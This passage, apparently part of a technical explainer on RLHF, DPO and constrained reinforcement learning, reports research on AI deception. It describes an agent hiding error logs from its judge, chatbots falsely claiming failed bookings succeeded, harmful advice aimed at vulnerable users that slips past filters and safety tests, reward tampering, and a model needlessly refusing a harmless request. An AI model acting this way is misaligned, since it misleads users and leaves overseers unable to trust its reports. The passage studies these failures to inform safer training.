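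"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if each state always looks the same to the judge, and RLHF picks a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, then the picked policy must have a larger average overestimate than the optimal one, a smaller average underestimate, or both. For any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals its apparent return minus its true return. This difference is larger for the policy RLHF picks, because its apparent return is higher than the optimal policy's and its true return is lower.

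#### Hiding an error message

In one example, an agent installs software, and a person judges it by reading a log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. Success is worth another 10 and failure −5. The agent can also try to install CUDA with error messages switched off, which keeps any failure out of the log. People dislike hidden failures, so these are worth −6.

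If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the person thinks the two explanations are equally likely. A log without CUDA then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, but a hidden failure is worth −5. The table also gives the results when the installation succeeds one time in ten and the person is 90 per cent sure that the agent hid a failure if CUDA is missing from the log.

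| Policy | True return, trusting judge | Apparent return, trusting judge | True return, suspicious judge | Apparent return, suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting judge, the best policy is to try the installation and show any errors, but RLHF trains the agent to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, because people overestimate the result by 1.5 on average. With the suspicious judge, the best policy is to stop, because the installation will probably fail. But stopping looks like a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the agent to try the installation openly. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 in true return to show that it isn't hiding anything.

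Making the judge more suspicious therefore does not always help. If the chance of success is above one third, RLHF learns the right policy when the judge is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. If the chance of success is below one third but above zero, RLHF does not learn the right policy, however suspicious the judge is.

#### Modelling what people believe

If developers knew what people believed about each observation, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would then determine the return of each course of behaviour up to a constant and any changes that average to zero under every belief. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Developers can learn only an average of the two returns from people's answers, weighted by those people's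 beliefs. The inferred return for one case could be far too high if the other were low enough to compensate, and the agent might still learn to switch the messages off. This is the same kind of ambiguity as successor redistribution, with a person's beliefs in place of the dynamics.

In other cases the ambiguity disappears because each state's single reward has to fit many different courses of behaviour. Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

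Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings with a simulated judge whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the optimal policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, since the data still allowed for unsafe rewards. The test shows that the correction can work, but real developers would have to find out what people believe. That is difficult because people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

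*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows that developers don't need to know evaluators' exact beliefs if they have a model flexible enough to cover them. The paper suggests building one from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to resemble the evaluators, but this proposal is preliminary.

### Showing people the consequences

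Another approach is to give people better information before they judge. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that people who rate a chatbot's advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence this prediction. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a good rating by implying that a product has a feature it lacks. In their method, hindsight simulation, people rate the advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens next, such as the customer buying the product and finding the feature missing.

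Liang and colleagues tested their method, which uses simulated outcomes, on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. It served users' true interests better than ordinary RLHF, both with proximal policy optimisation and with DPO. In a study with human users, people who talked to a chatbot trained this way achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied. Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own world model, because the chatbot's advice no longer shapes what the judge expects.

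The simulation still has to be accurate about whatever affects the outcome. Suppose that instead of one lucky climb, people saw 20 simulated climbs in rain, with ten falls. Someone who judges returns would put the average cost of the stairs at 6 and prefer them to the ramp only 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as someone who judges regret. If the simulator still used the dry-weather probability of a fall, about two of the 20 climbs would end in one, and the person judging returns would prefer the stairs 73 per cent of the time.

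#### Asking about simulated behaviour

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) also uses simulated behaviour, mainly so that people can judge accidents without anyone causing them. It learns a world model from safe behaviour, then asks people to judge clips that the model generates. The original 2020 version worked in two simple tasks, two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game. It learned the dynamics from random actions and used a program in place of human judges.

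Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested it with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. An agent had to collect three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge.

1. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid the edge. The researchers trained a world model on the resulting 15,000 recordings to predict future images.
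2. The world model generated 500 clips from random actions. One contractor drew a curve for each clip to show how good the situation was at every moment, and the researchers trained a reward model on the curves. This took 8 hours.
3. The researchers searched for actions that the reward model scored especially high or low, generated 200 more clips from them, and had a contractor judge these in another 2 hours.
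4. They retrained the reward model. The agent then planned in the real arena by simulating 128 random series of actions, carrying out the first half of the best one and planning again.

The search for extreme scores uses model exploitation to find the reward model's errors. If the reward model wrongly gave a strange scene a high score, the search would tend to find that scene, and the contractor could correct the score before the agent acted on it.

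The agent collected two apples on average. Its training involved between a third and a twentieth as many falls as standard reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena, and all of its falls were mistakes by the contractors. The standard agent collected all three apples but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. An agent that moved at random collected one apple and fell in about half of its attempts.

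Another version of the arena tested reward tampering. The standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. It learned to keep its reward high by pushing them apart, and it collected hardly any apples. Only the ReQueST agents managed the task, because their reward came from their own model's predictions and the contractors had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

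Most of the human effort went into the world model. Its predictions improved steadily with more recordings, while the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves. The type of feedback also mattered. When contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed it eating one. The curves measured distance to the nearest apple, so an agent that followed them alone would have stood beside an apple without eating it. The researchers therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 for eating.

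Removing every fall from the recordings did not make the agent significantly less safe. The contractors gave low scores near the edge, so the agent still kept away from it. This works only if danger is visible in advance. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the cup drops. Wet stairs may be similar. If every recorded climb was safe, the world model would generate only safe climbs, and people would have no reason to mark the stairs as dangerous.

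The method also needs people who can explore safely, which may be hard in tasks such as helicopter aerobatics. People must be able to recognise unsafe behaviour too. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise, in which case asking people about simulated clips would not help.

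## Language models: exact text dynamics, uncertain people and tools

ReQueST had to learn an arena's dynamics from recordings. When a language model writes a single answer, there are no dynamics to learn, because each new token (a word or piece of a word) goes on the end of the text.

### Writing as a decision problem

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token appended, with probability 1. An end token finishes the answer and leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. There is no discount, and the only reward is the score of the finished answer, given at the end token.

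A program that joins two pieces of text is a perfect world model for this problem, so prediction errors can't build up over a long answer as they do with learned dynamics. Each action has only one possible next state, so successor redistribution can change only the rewards of transitions that never happen. The text never returns to an earlier state, so the model can't collect reward by repeating a cycle of states.

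A positive constant added to every token's reward would still favour longer answers. At +0.01 a token, an answer 500 tokens longer earns an extra 5.

*CPGD* (2025) also describes a coarser version, in which the whole answer is one action. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the same language model defines a policy in both versions. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) classifies RLHF as a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward. The best policy is easier to find in the whole-answer version, but the token version can show which words contributed to the score.

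### Reward minus divergence

If developers trained only on the reward model's score, the language model would drift towards whatever text scores highest. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model that training starts from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a prompt x is

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

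maximise E[r(x, y)] − βD(π ‖ π_ref)

With c = −r, this is the same as minimising E[c(x, y)] + βD(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. This penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

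where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

E[r(x, y)] − βD(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − βD(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence from π* is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. In terms of cost, π* is the reference probability times exp(−c/β), divided by the same Z(x).

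Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better answer's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), or about 7.4, so its probability becomes 7.4/8.4 = 0.88. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Probability of the better answer | Expected reward | Divergence | Reward minus β × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
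| 0.88 (optimum) | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The trained model's behaviour depends as much on the reference model as on the reward. If the reference model wrote the better answer only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise that to about 7 per cent.

Control as inference gives the same formula, with β as the temperature and the reference model in place of an even choice between routes. In the robot example, taking exponentials of random costs made the stairs in rain look better than they were. That error doesn't arise here, because each finished answer has exactly one score.

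### Direct Preference Optimization

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers. DPO avoids the calculation by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.28 for the better answer and −0.72 for the worse one. Adding β log Z(x), which is 0.72, recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term containing Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore put the first term directly into the usual loss for comparisons and train the language model on it:

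−log σ(β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Here σ is the logistic function. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

*Direct Preference Optimization* treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, because that function cancels in both π* and the comparisons. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, every family of equivalent rewards has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref), so DPO can represent any reward that the comparisons could support. But we can't learn from comparisons within a prompt whether either answer is acceptable. Two dangerous answers to one question could have the same implied rewards as two excellent answers to another.

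Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rate was 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO.

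#### Giving credit to single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again for the token version of the problem. Let V(s) be the highest expected reward, minus the divergence penalty, that a model can obtain from the text s onwards. Under the optimal policy,

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the token's reward after potential shaping with V. It is also the token's optimal advantage in the penalised problem, measured relative to the reference model. DPO therefore learns an advantage for every token, although people compare only complete answers.

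Comparisons between complete answers can't show whether the reward came from the first word or the last, but in text this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose two token-level reward functions give every complete answer the same total. The state contains every earlier token, so the difference between the two rewards' running totals depends only on the state, which makes it a potential. Potential shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so DPO's target is the same for both rewards.

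In one test, the researchers altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The trained model gave low rewards to the altered words and similar rewards to the rest. They describe this as early, qualitative evidence.

The paper's theory relies on the special structure of text. The proof that each reward has its own Q-function requires that the text never return to an earlier state, and the paper notes that the result fails in general decision problems. The formula for recovering a reward from Q also assumes that each token fully determines the next state.

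### A wrong reward under exact dynamics

A perfect model of the text predicts what the answer will be, but not whether people will like it. If the reward model swapped the scores in the two-answer example, the worse answer would end up with a probability of 0.88.

As with the parcel detector, rare mistakes can be just as damaging. Suppose the reference model uses a certain flattering phrase in one answer in 10,000, and the reward model wrongly adds 10 to the score of any answer that contains it but otherwise scores all answers equally. The optimal policy uses the phrase in about 1.5 per cent of its answers at β = 2, 69 per cent at β = 1, and nearly all of them at β = 0.5. Yet a test of the reward model on 1,000 pairs of ordinary answers has about an 80 per cent chance of never including the phrase, so a high accuracy score wouldn't rule out the mistake.

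Lambert and Calandra call this kind of problem objective mismatch, the term Lambert and others had used for world models that predict well but lead to poor control. Developers build the three parts of RLHF separately. They judge the reward model by how often it agrees with people on held-out comparisons, train the language model to raise the reward model's score, and evaluate the result with other tests. Improving one part doesn't necessarily improve the others, though engineers commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is getting better.

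They link the mismatch to familiar faults in chatbots, such as long-winded answers and needless refusals. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently confusing a computer program with a living creature. Their paper argues its case without experiments, so it doesn't establish how much of this behaviour the mismatch causes. They accept that DPO ties the reward model and the language model together, but choosing the comparisons and the evaluation remains as hard as before.

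#### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of continued optimisation against a reward model. Measuring human preferences precisely would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first but eventually fell as optimisation continued, an effect they called over-optimisation.

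For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, while the gain falls back to zero at log d = a/b. So whatever a and b are, the model loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, if the formula holds that far.

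Over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

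*From r to Q* reports a similar pattern when a trained model answers using beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step instead of one. With a DPO model, this amounts to searching for text with a high implied reward. Keeping five texts raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent over ordinary generation. With more than five, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell.

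DPO can also move probability towards text that nobody has judged. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that the chosen answers should become less likely on average if the reference model was first fine-tuned on them, as is common. The lost probability goes to other answers that nobody has compared.

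#### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, and the divergence is at most K. The average gain in true reward then satisfies

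gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two parts because a policy's choice of answers is limited by both its divergence and the available comparisons. A divergence of K allows roughly as much choice as picking from e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest.

Because of the logarithm, the limit set by the data rises slowly as comparisons are added. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The paper advises increasing the allowed divergence in line with log M, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more divergence.

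The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers generated 8,192 answers and used best-of-n to pick one by its proxy score. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score for any n grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for a curve based on log M and 80.3 per cent for one based on √M. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the answers by the exponential formula for π* instead of using best-of-n.

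The bound explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses, because it stays flat as K increases. Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find the best n for each proxy. Developers who work with real people have no such score, so they can't easily tell when to stop. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and didn't train a language model against the proxies. They leave both to future work.

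Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the answers that optimisation produces, then retrain the reward model. Lambert and Calandra cite a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, on how ChatGPT's developers used this approach against evasive and long-winded answers. This approach creates a second feedback loop, because people's reactions to one version of the model shape the next.

### Where the exact model ends

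In a conversation, a person replies after the model writes its end token, so the next state contains words that the model can influence but can't control. If the model uses a tool to run a search, execute a program or book a flight, the next state likewise contains a result that no rule for joining text can predict.

*ArCHer* (2024) trains language models for such tasks on two levels. At the upper level, each complete utterance is one action, the environment supplies a reward and the next state, and a critic learns how good each utterance is. At the lower level, the model writes the utterance token by token and receives a single reward from the critic at the end. The dynamics are therefore known exactly within an utterance, but the critic has to learn from experience what tends to follow it.

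Once outcomes depend on chance, DPO's formula is no longer exact. For a task with several steps, the token formula now has to use the average of V(s′) over the possible next states. Adding it up over a whole course of events gives

total reward = V(s₀) + Σ β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + luck

where luck is the sum, over all steps, of the value of the state that actually followed minus its average value. The policy's probabilities can account for the first two terms but not for luck.

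Suppose a language model directs the robot by writing either "stairs" or "ramp", and people compare the resulting returns. They prefer a safe climb to the ramp with probability 0.88 and almost never prefer a fall. If the robot falls 40 per cent of the time, they prefer the stairs in about 53 per cent of comparisons. DPO uses only the words, so it makes "stairs" the more likely instruction, although the average cost is 5 for the stairs and 3 for the ramp. It would favour the stairs until the fall probability reached about 0.43, but the ramp has the lower average cost once that probability exceeds 0.2. A reward model that also took the outcome as input could learn the cost of a fall from the same comparisons, and a planner could then average over outcomes.

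### Training on users' reactions

Companies can collect users' thumbs-up ratings for free, which makes them an attractive reward. But training on these ratings makes the user part of the environment that the model learns to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. They repeatedly collected conversations, picked out the ones that satisfied the simulated users most and least, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those with KTO.

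In one task, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. This is the hidden installation failure from Lang and colleagues' example, except that here the behaviour emerged in training.

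In other tasks, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft when a user wanted approval, and to agree with extreme political views. It began doing this within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and rarely behaved this way.

The simulated users are a learned world model, and they may be easier to please than real people. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback is unrealistic for most users, so they also tested what happens when few users reward harmful answers. When only 2 per cent of users in a therapy task were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

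The formula for the optimum helps explain why being rare does so little to protect vulnerable users. Suppose an encouraging answer gets a reward of +1 from vulnerable users and −1 from others, while an honest answer gets the opposite. Being honest with everyone gets an average reward of 0.96, and encouraging only the vulnerable users gets 1. The difference is only 0.04, but the optimum is calculated separately for each prompt. For a vulnerable user's prompt, the rewards for the two answers differ by 2, so at β = 0.5, with both answers equally likely at first, the encouraging answer reaches a probability of 0.98. The share of vulnerable users doesn't appear in this calculation. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it could still fail to learn such a rare pattern, but the network in this experiment did learn it.

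#### Safeguards that change the behaviour

Mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to get good feedback by steering users away from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to catch this than the lies.

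Public tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change in the trained models. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. These tests average over many ordinary prompts, but the trained models gave harmful answers only to particular users.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't answer the question either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's message. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answers.

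All these conversations had only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues expected longer ones to encourage more manipulation, because a model could then benefit from changing what a user does later. They tried up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than the short conversations did. They think this is because their training method works poorly over many turns, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

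## Harm as a separate cost

In the earlier examples, one cost covered both the effort of a route and the damage from a fall. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often separate the two. They use the reward for the task and the word "cost" only for harm, which the agent has to keep below a limit. This cost measures something different from the reward, so it is not the reward with its sign reversed.

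Suppose the robot's reward depends only on travel time, which is 1 minute by the stairs and 3 minutes by the ramp. Separately, the designer requires that the robot fall on no more than 5 per cent of its trips. In dry weather, a robot that always took the stairs would fall on 10 per cent of trips, and one that always took the ramp would be slower than necessary. The best policy is to take the stairs on half of the trips, so that the robot falls on 5 per cent of them and has a mean travel time of 2 minutes. In rain, the robot can take the stairs on only one trip in ten without exceeding the limit, and its mean travel time rises to 2.8 minutes.

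A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with at least one cost function c and a limit d on its expected total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ d

For the robot, c is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of a fall, and the limit d is 0.05. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a limit hard if it equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and soft if it is higher. The robot's limit is soft, so it allows falls as long as they are rare. Some requirements suit a hard limit better, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians.

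### Solving the problem with a known model

When a task has several steps, the expected return is not a linear function of the policy's action probabilities, because early choices affect which states the agent reaches later. It is linear in the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is the sum of ν(s, a) times the expected reward of each action, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. A designer who knows the dynamics can therefore treat the values of ν as the unknowns in a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. They must be non-negative, respect the cost limit and satisfy one equation for each state s:

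Σ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand sum over all earlier states and actions. The equation means an agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there from another state. Dividing ν(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of choosing a in that state.

The robot makes only one decision, so the programme has one unknown, the share x of trips by the stairs. In dry weather the programme minimises x + 3(1 − x) subject to 0.1x ≤ 0.05, which gives x = 0.5. If it starts to rain and the fall probability in the model stays at 0.1, the robot will still take the stairs on half its trips and will fall on 25 per cent of all trips, five times the limit.

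### Why a fixed penalty can't select the mixture

Another approach replaces the limit with a penalty. The Lagrangian adds a multiplier λ, which is never negative, times the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. For the robot in dry weather,

L(x, λ) = x + 3(1 − x) + λ(0.1x − 0.05)

If a policy breaks the limit, we can make L as high as we like by increasing λ. We can therefore solve the original problem by finding the x that minimises the highest value L can take over all λ. For any fixed λ, though, minimising L is the same as minimising travel time with λ minutes added for every fall.

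| Penalty per fall | Stairs, dry | Ramp | Best policy | Trips with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | Always stairs | 10% |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | Any mixture | 0% to 10% |
| 30 | 4 | 3 | Always ramp | 0% |

The correct multiplier is 20, because it is the only one at which the half-and-half policy is among the best. But always taking the stairs scores just as well at 20, even though it leads to twice as many falls as the limit allows, so no penalty makes the robot prefer the half-and-half policy to every other policy.

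Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier λ solves the problem. He illustrates the error with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy wins equally often, but a player who always chose rock would start losing as soon as the opponent adapted. Similarly, a good policy has to remain good when λ can change in response to it.

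Many algorithms change λ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. If λ changes slowly compared with the policy, the robot always takes the stairs until λ passes 20, then always takes the ramp until λ drops below 20 again. The fall rate is 0.05 above the limit on the stairs and 0.05 below it on the ramp, so the two phases last equally long. Over the whole of training the robot falls on 5 per cent of trips, but whenever training stops, the final policy uses only one route.

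Szepesvári proposes updating λ faster than the policy. When he simulated this on a problem with one state and two actions, the policy settled on the correct mixture, although slowly and with oscillations. When he updated the policy faster instead, it kept swinging between the two actions. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers that use two speeds update the policy faster, but he had not seen a complete proof that updating λ faster works.

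### Constraints and the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári argues that constrained problems count against it. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. With a constraint, the best policy may have to be random, and the best action in a state may depend on how often the agent starts in other states. For example, if half of the robot's trips stayed on one floor, where it never falls, and the limit applied to all trips together, the robot could take the dry stairs on every remaining trip.

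No single reward on the same states and actions can reproduce this behaviour in general. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that stays the same over time also cannot express a wider class of goals, which are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. An adaptive multiplier avoids this limitation because it changes the combined reward during training.

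The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of choice explains what goes wrong. A coin toss between two options has an expected utility halfway between theirs, so someone who maximises expected utility never prefers the toss to both options. But the robot's designer ranks the half-and-half policy, which is such a toss, above both the ramp and the stairs. The stairs rank last because they break the limit.

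A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the limit does not match what the designer wants. If every fall does the same damage, raising the fall rate from 4 to 5 per cent is as bad as raising it from 5 to 6, and a fixed penalty per fall represents this better than a limit. At any penalty below 20 minutes, the robot should take the dry stairs every time. This reply seems right when someone can name the penalty. It is weaker when the limit comes from outside, for example from a law or a workshop that can repair only five robots per hundred trips. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to specify which requirements goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

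Choosing the stairs at random would be hard to justify after an accident, and Szepesvári raises the same concern about self-driving cars. But without randomness, the robot can only take the ramp, which raises its mean time from 2 minutes to 3. In larger problems, even checking whether any non-random policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. However, a problem with n limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states.

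Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for constrained problems, but that work on single rewards is still valuable. An algorithm that improves a policy step by step for one reward can also handle a constraint if another process keeps adjusting the weights on reward and cost.

### When a single weighted reward is enough

A fixed penalty is enough when it makes only one policy best and that policy meets the limit. If the robot were allowed to fall on 15 per cent of trips, it could take the dry stairs every time and no penalty would be needed. If it were not allowed to fall at all, any penalty above 20 would keep it on the ramp.

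A fixed penalty can also select a mixture if the objective favours randomness. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) considers objectives with a strictly convex penalty on the policy, such as its negative entropy, which guarantees a single best policy. It proves that, under a mild condition on the limits, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward r − λ*c, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. At a temperature of 1, the robot takes the dry stairs with probability σ(2 − 0.1λ), where σ is the logistic function, so the probability is one half when λ = 20.

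Small errors in the penalty matter more when entropy has less weight. At a temperature of 1, penalties of 19 and 21 give probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48. At 0.1, they give about 0.73 and 0.27.

The correct penalty also depends on the dynamics. Without an entropy term, it is 20 in dry weather but 4 in rain, when a trip by the stairs is five times as likely to end in a fall. If a designer set the penalty to 4 in rain and kept it in dry weather, the robot would take the stairs every time, at an average penalised time of 1.4 minutes, and fall on 10 per cent of trips. Keeping the penalty at 20 in rain would make the robot use the ramp, which is safe but slower than the limit requires. The limit of 5 per cent doesn't need to change with the weather.

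### Helpfulness and harm in language models

A person judging a chatbot's answers may have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Refusing to explain how to make a bomb is harmless but unhelpful, while clear instructions would help the person asking and endanger others. A single preference between the two answers shows which aim the judge put first, but not how helpful or harmful each answer is.

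In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harm judgements and safety labels. The labels were necessary because comparisons determine cost only up to an added constant, and a limit on cost needs a fixed zero point. The cost model therefore learned to give unsafe answers a cost above 0 and safe ones a cost below 0.

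They then trained the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The multiplier, which set the weight on the cost, rose when the average cost was above the limit and fell when it was below. After three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small model, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53 to about 2.5 per cent, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Fixed weights on the cost tended to favour either helpfulness or harmlessness and make the other worse.

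RLHF includes a strictly convex divergence penalty, so some fixed weight would in principle give the same optimum. Developers would have to find that weight, which would change with the prompts, the reference model and the strength of the penalty. Adjusting the multiplier during training is a way to search for it.

The limit applies to the average cost, which can hide rare harm. If nine safe answers have a cost of −1 each and one dangerous answer has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, and the model satisfies a limit of 0. A limit on the robot's falls avoids this problem because a safe trip has a cost of 0 and can't offset a fall. Over-optimisation is also possible, because training can favour dangerous answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

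*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) questions whether the Bradley–Terry formula suits harm. It argues that safety costs are asymmetric and heavy-tailed, with a few outcomes far worse than the rest, and that the formula leads learners to underestimate the risk. As with the robot's falls, a limited number of comparisons may not reveal how much worse those outcomes are. The paper's alternative method did better than earlier ones on both safety and reward in its tests.

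### Learning a limit or correcting the reward

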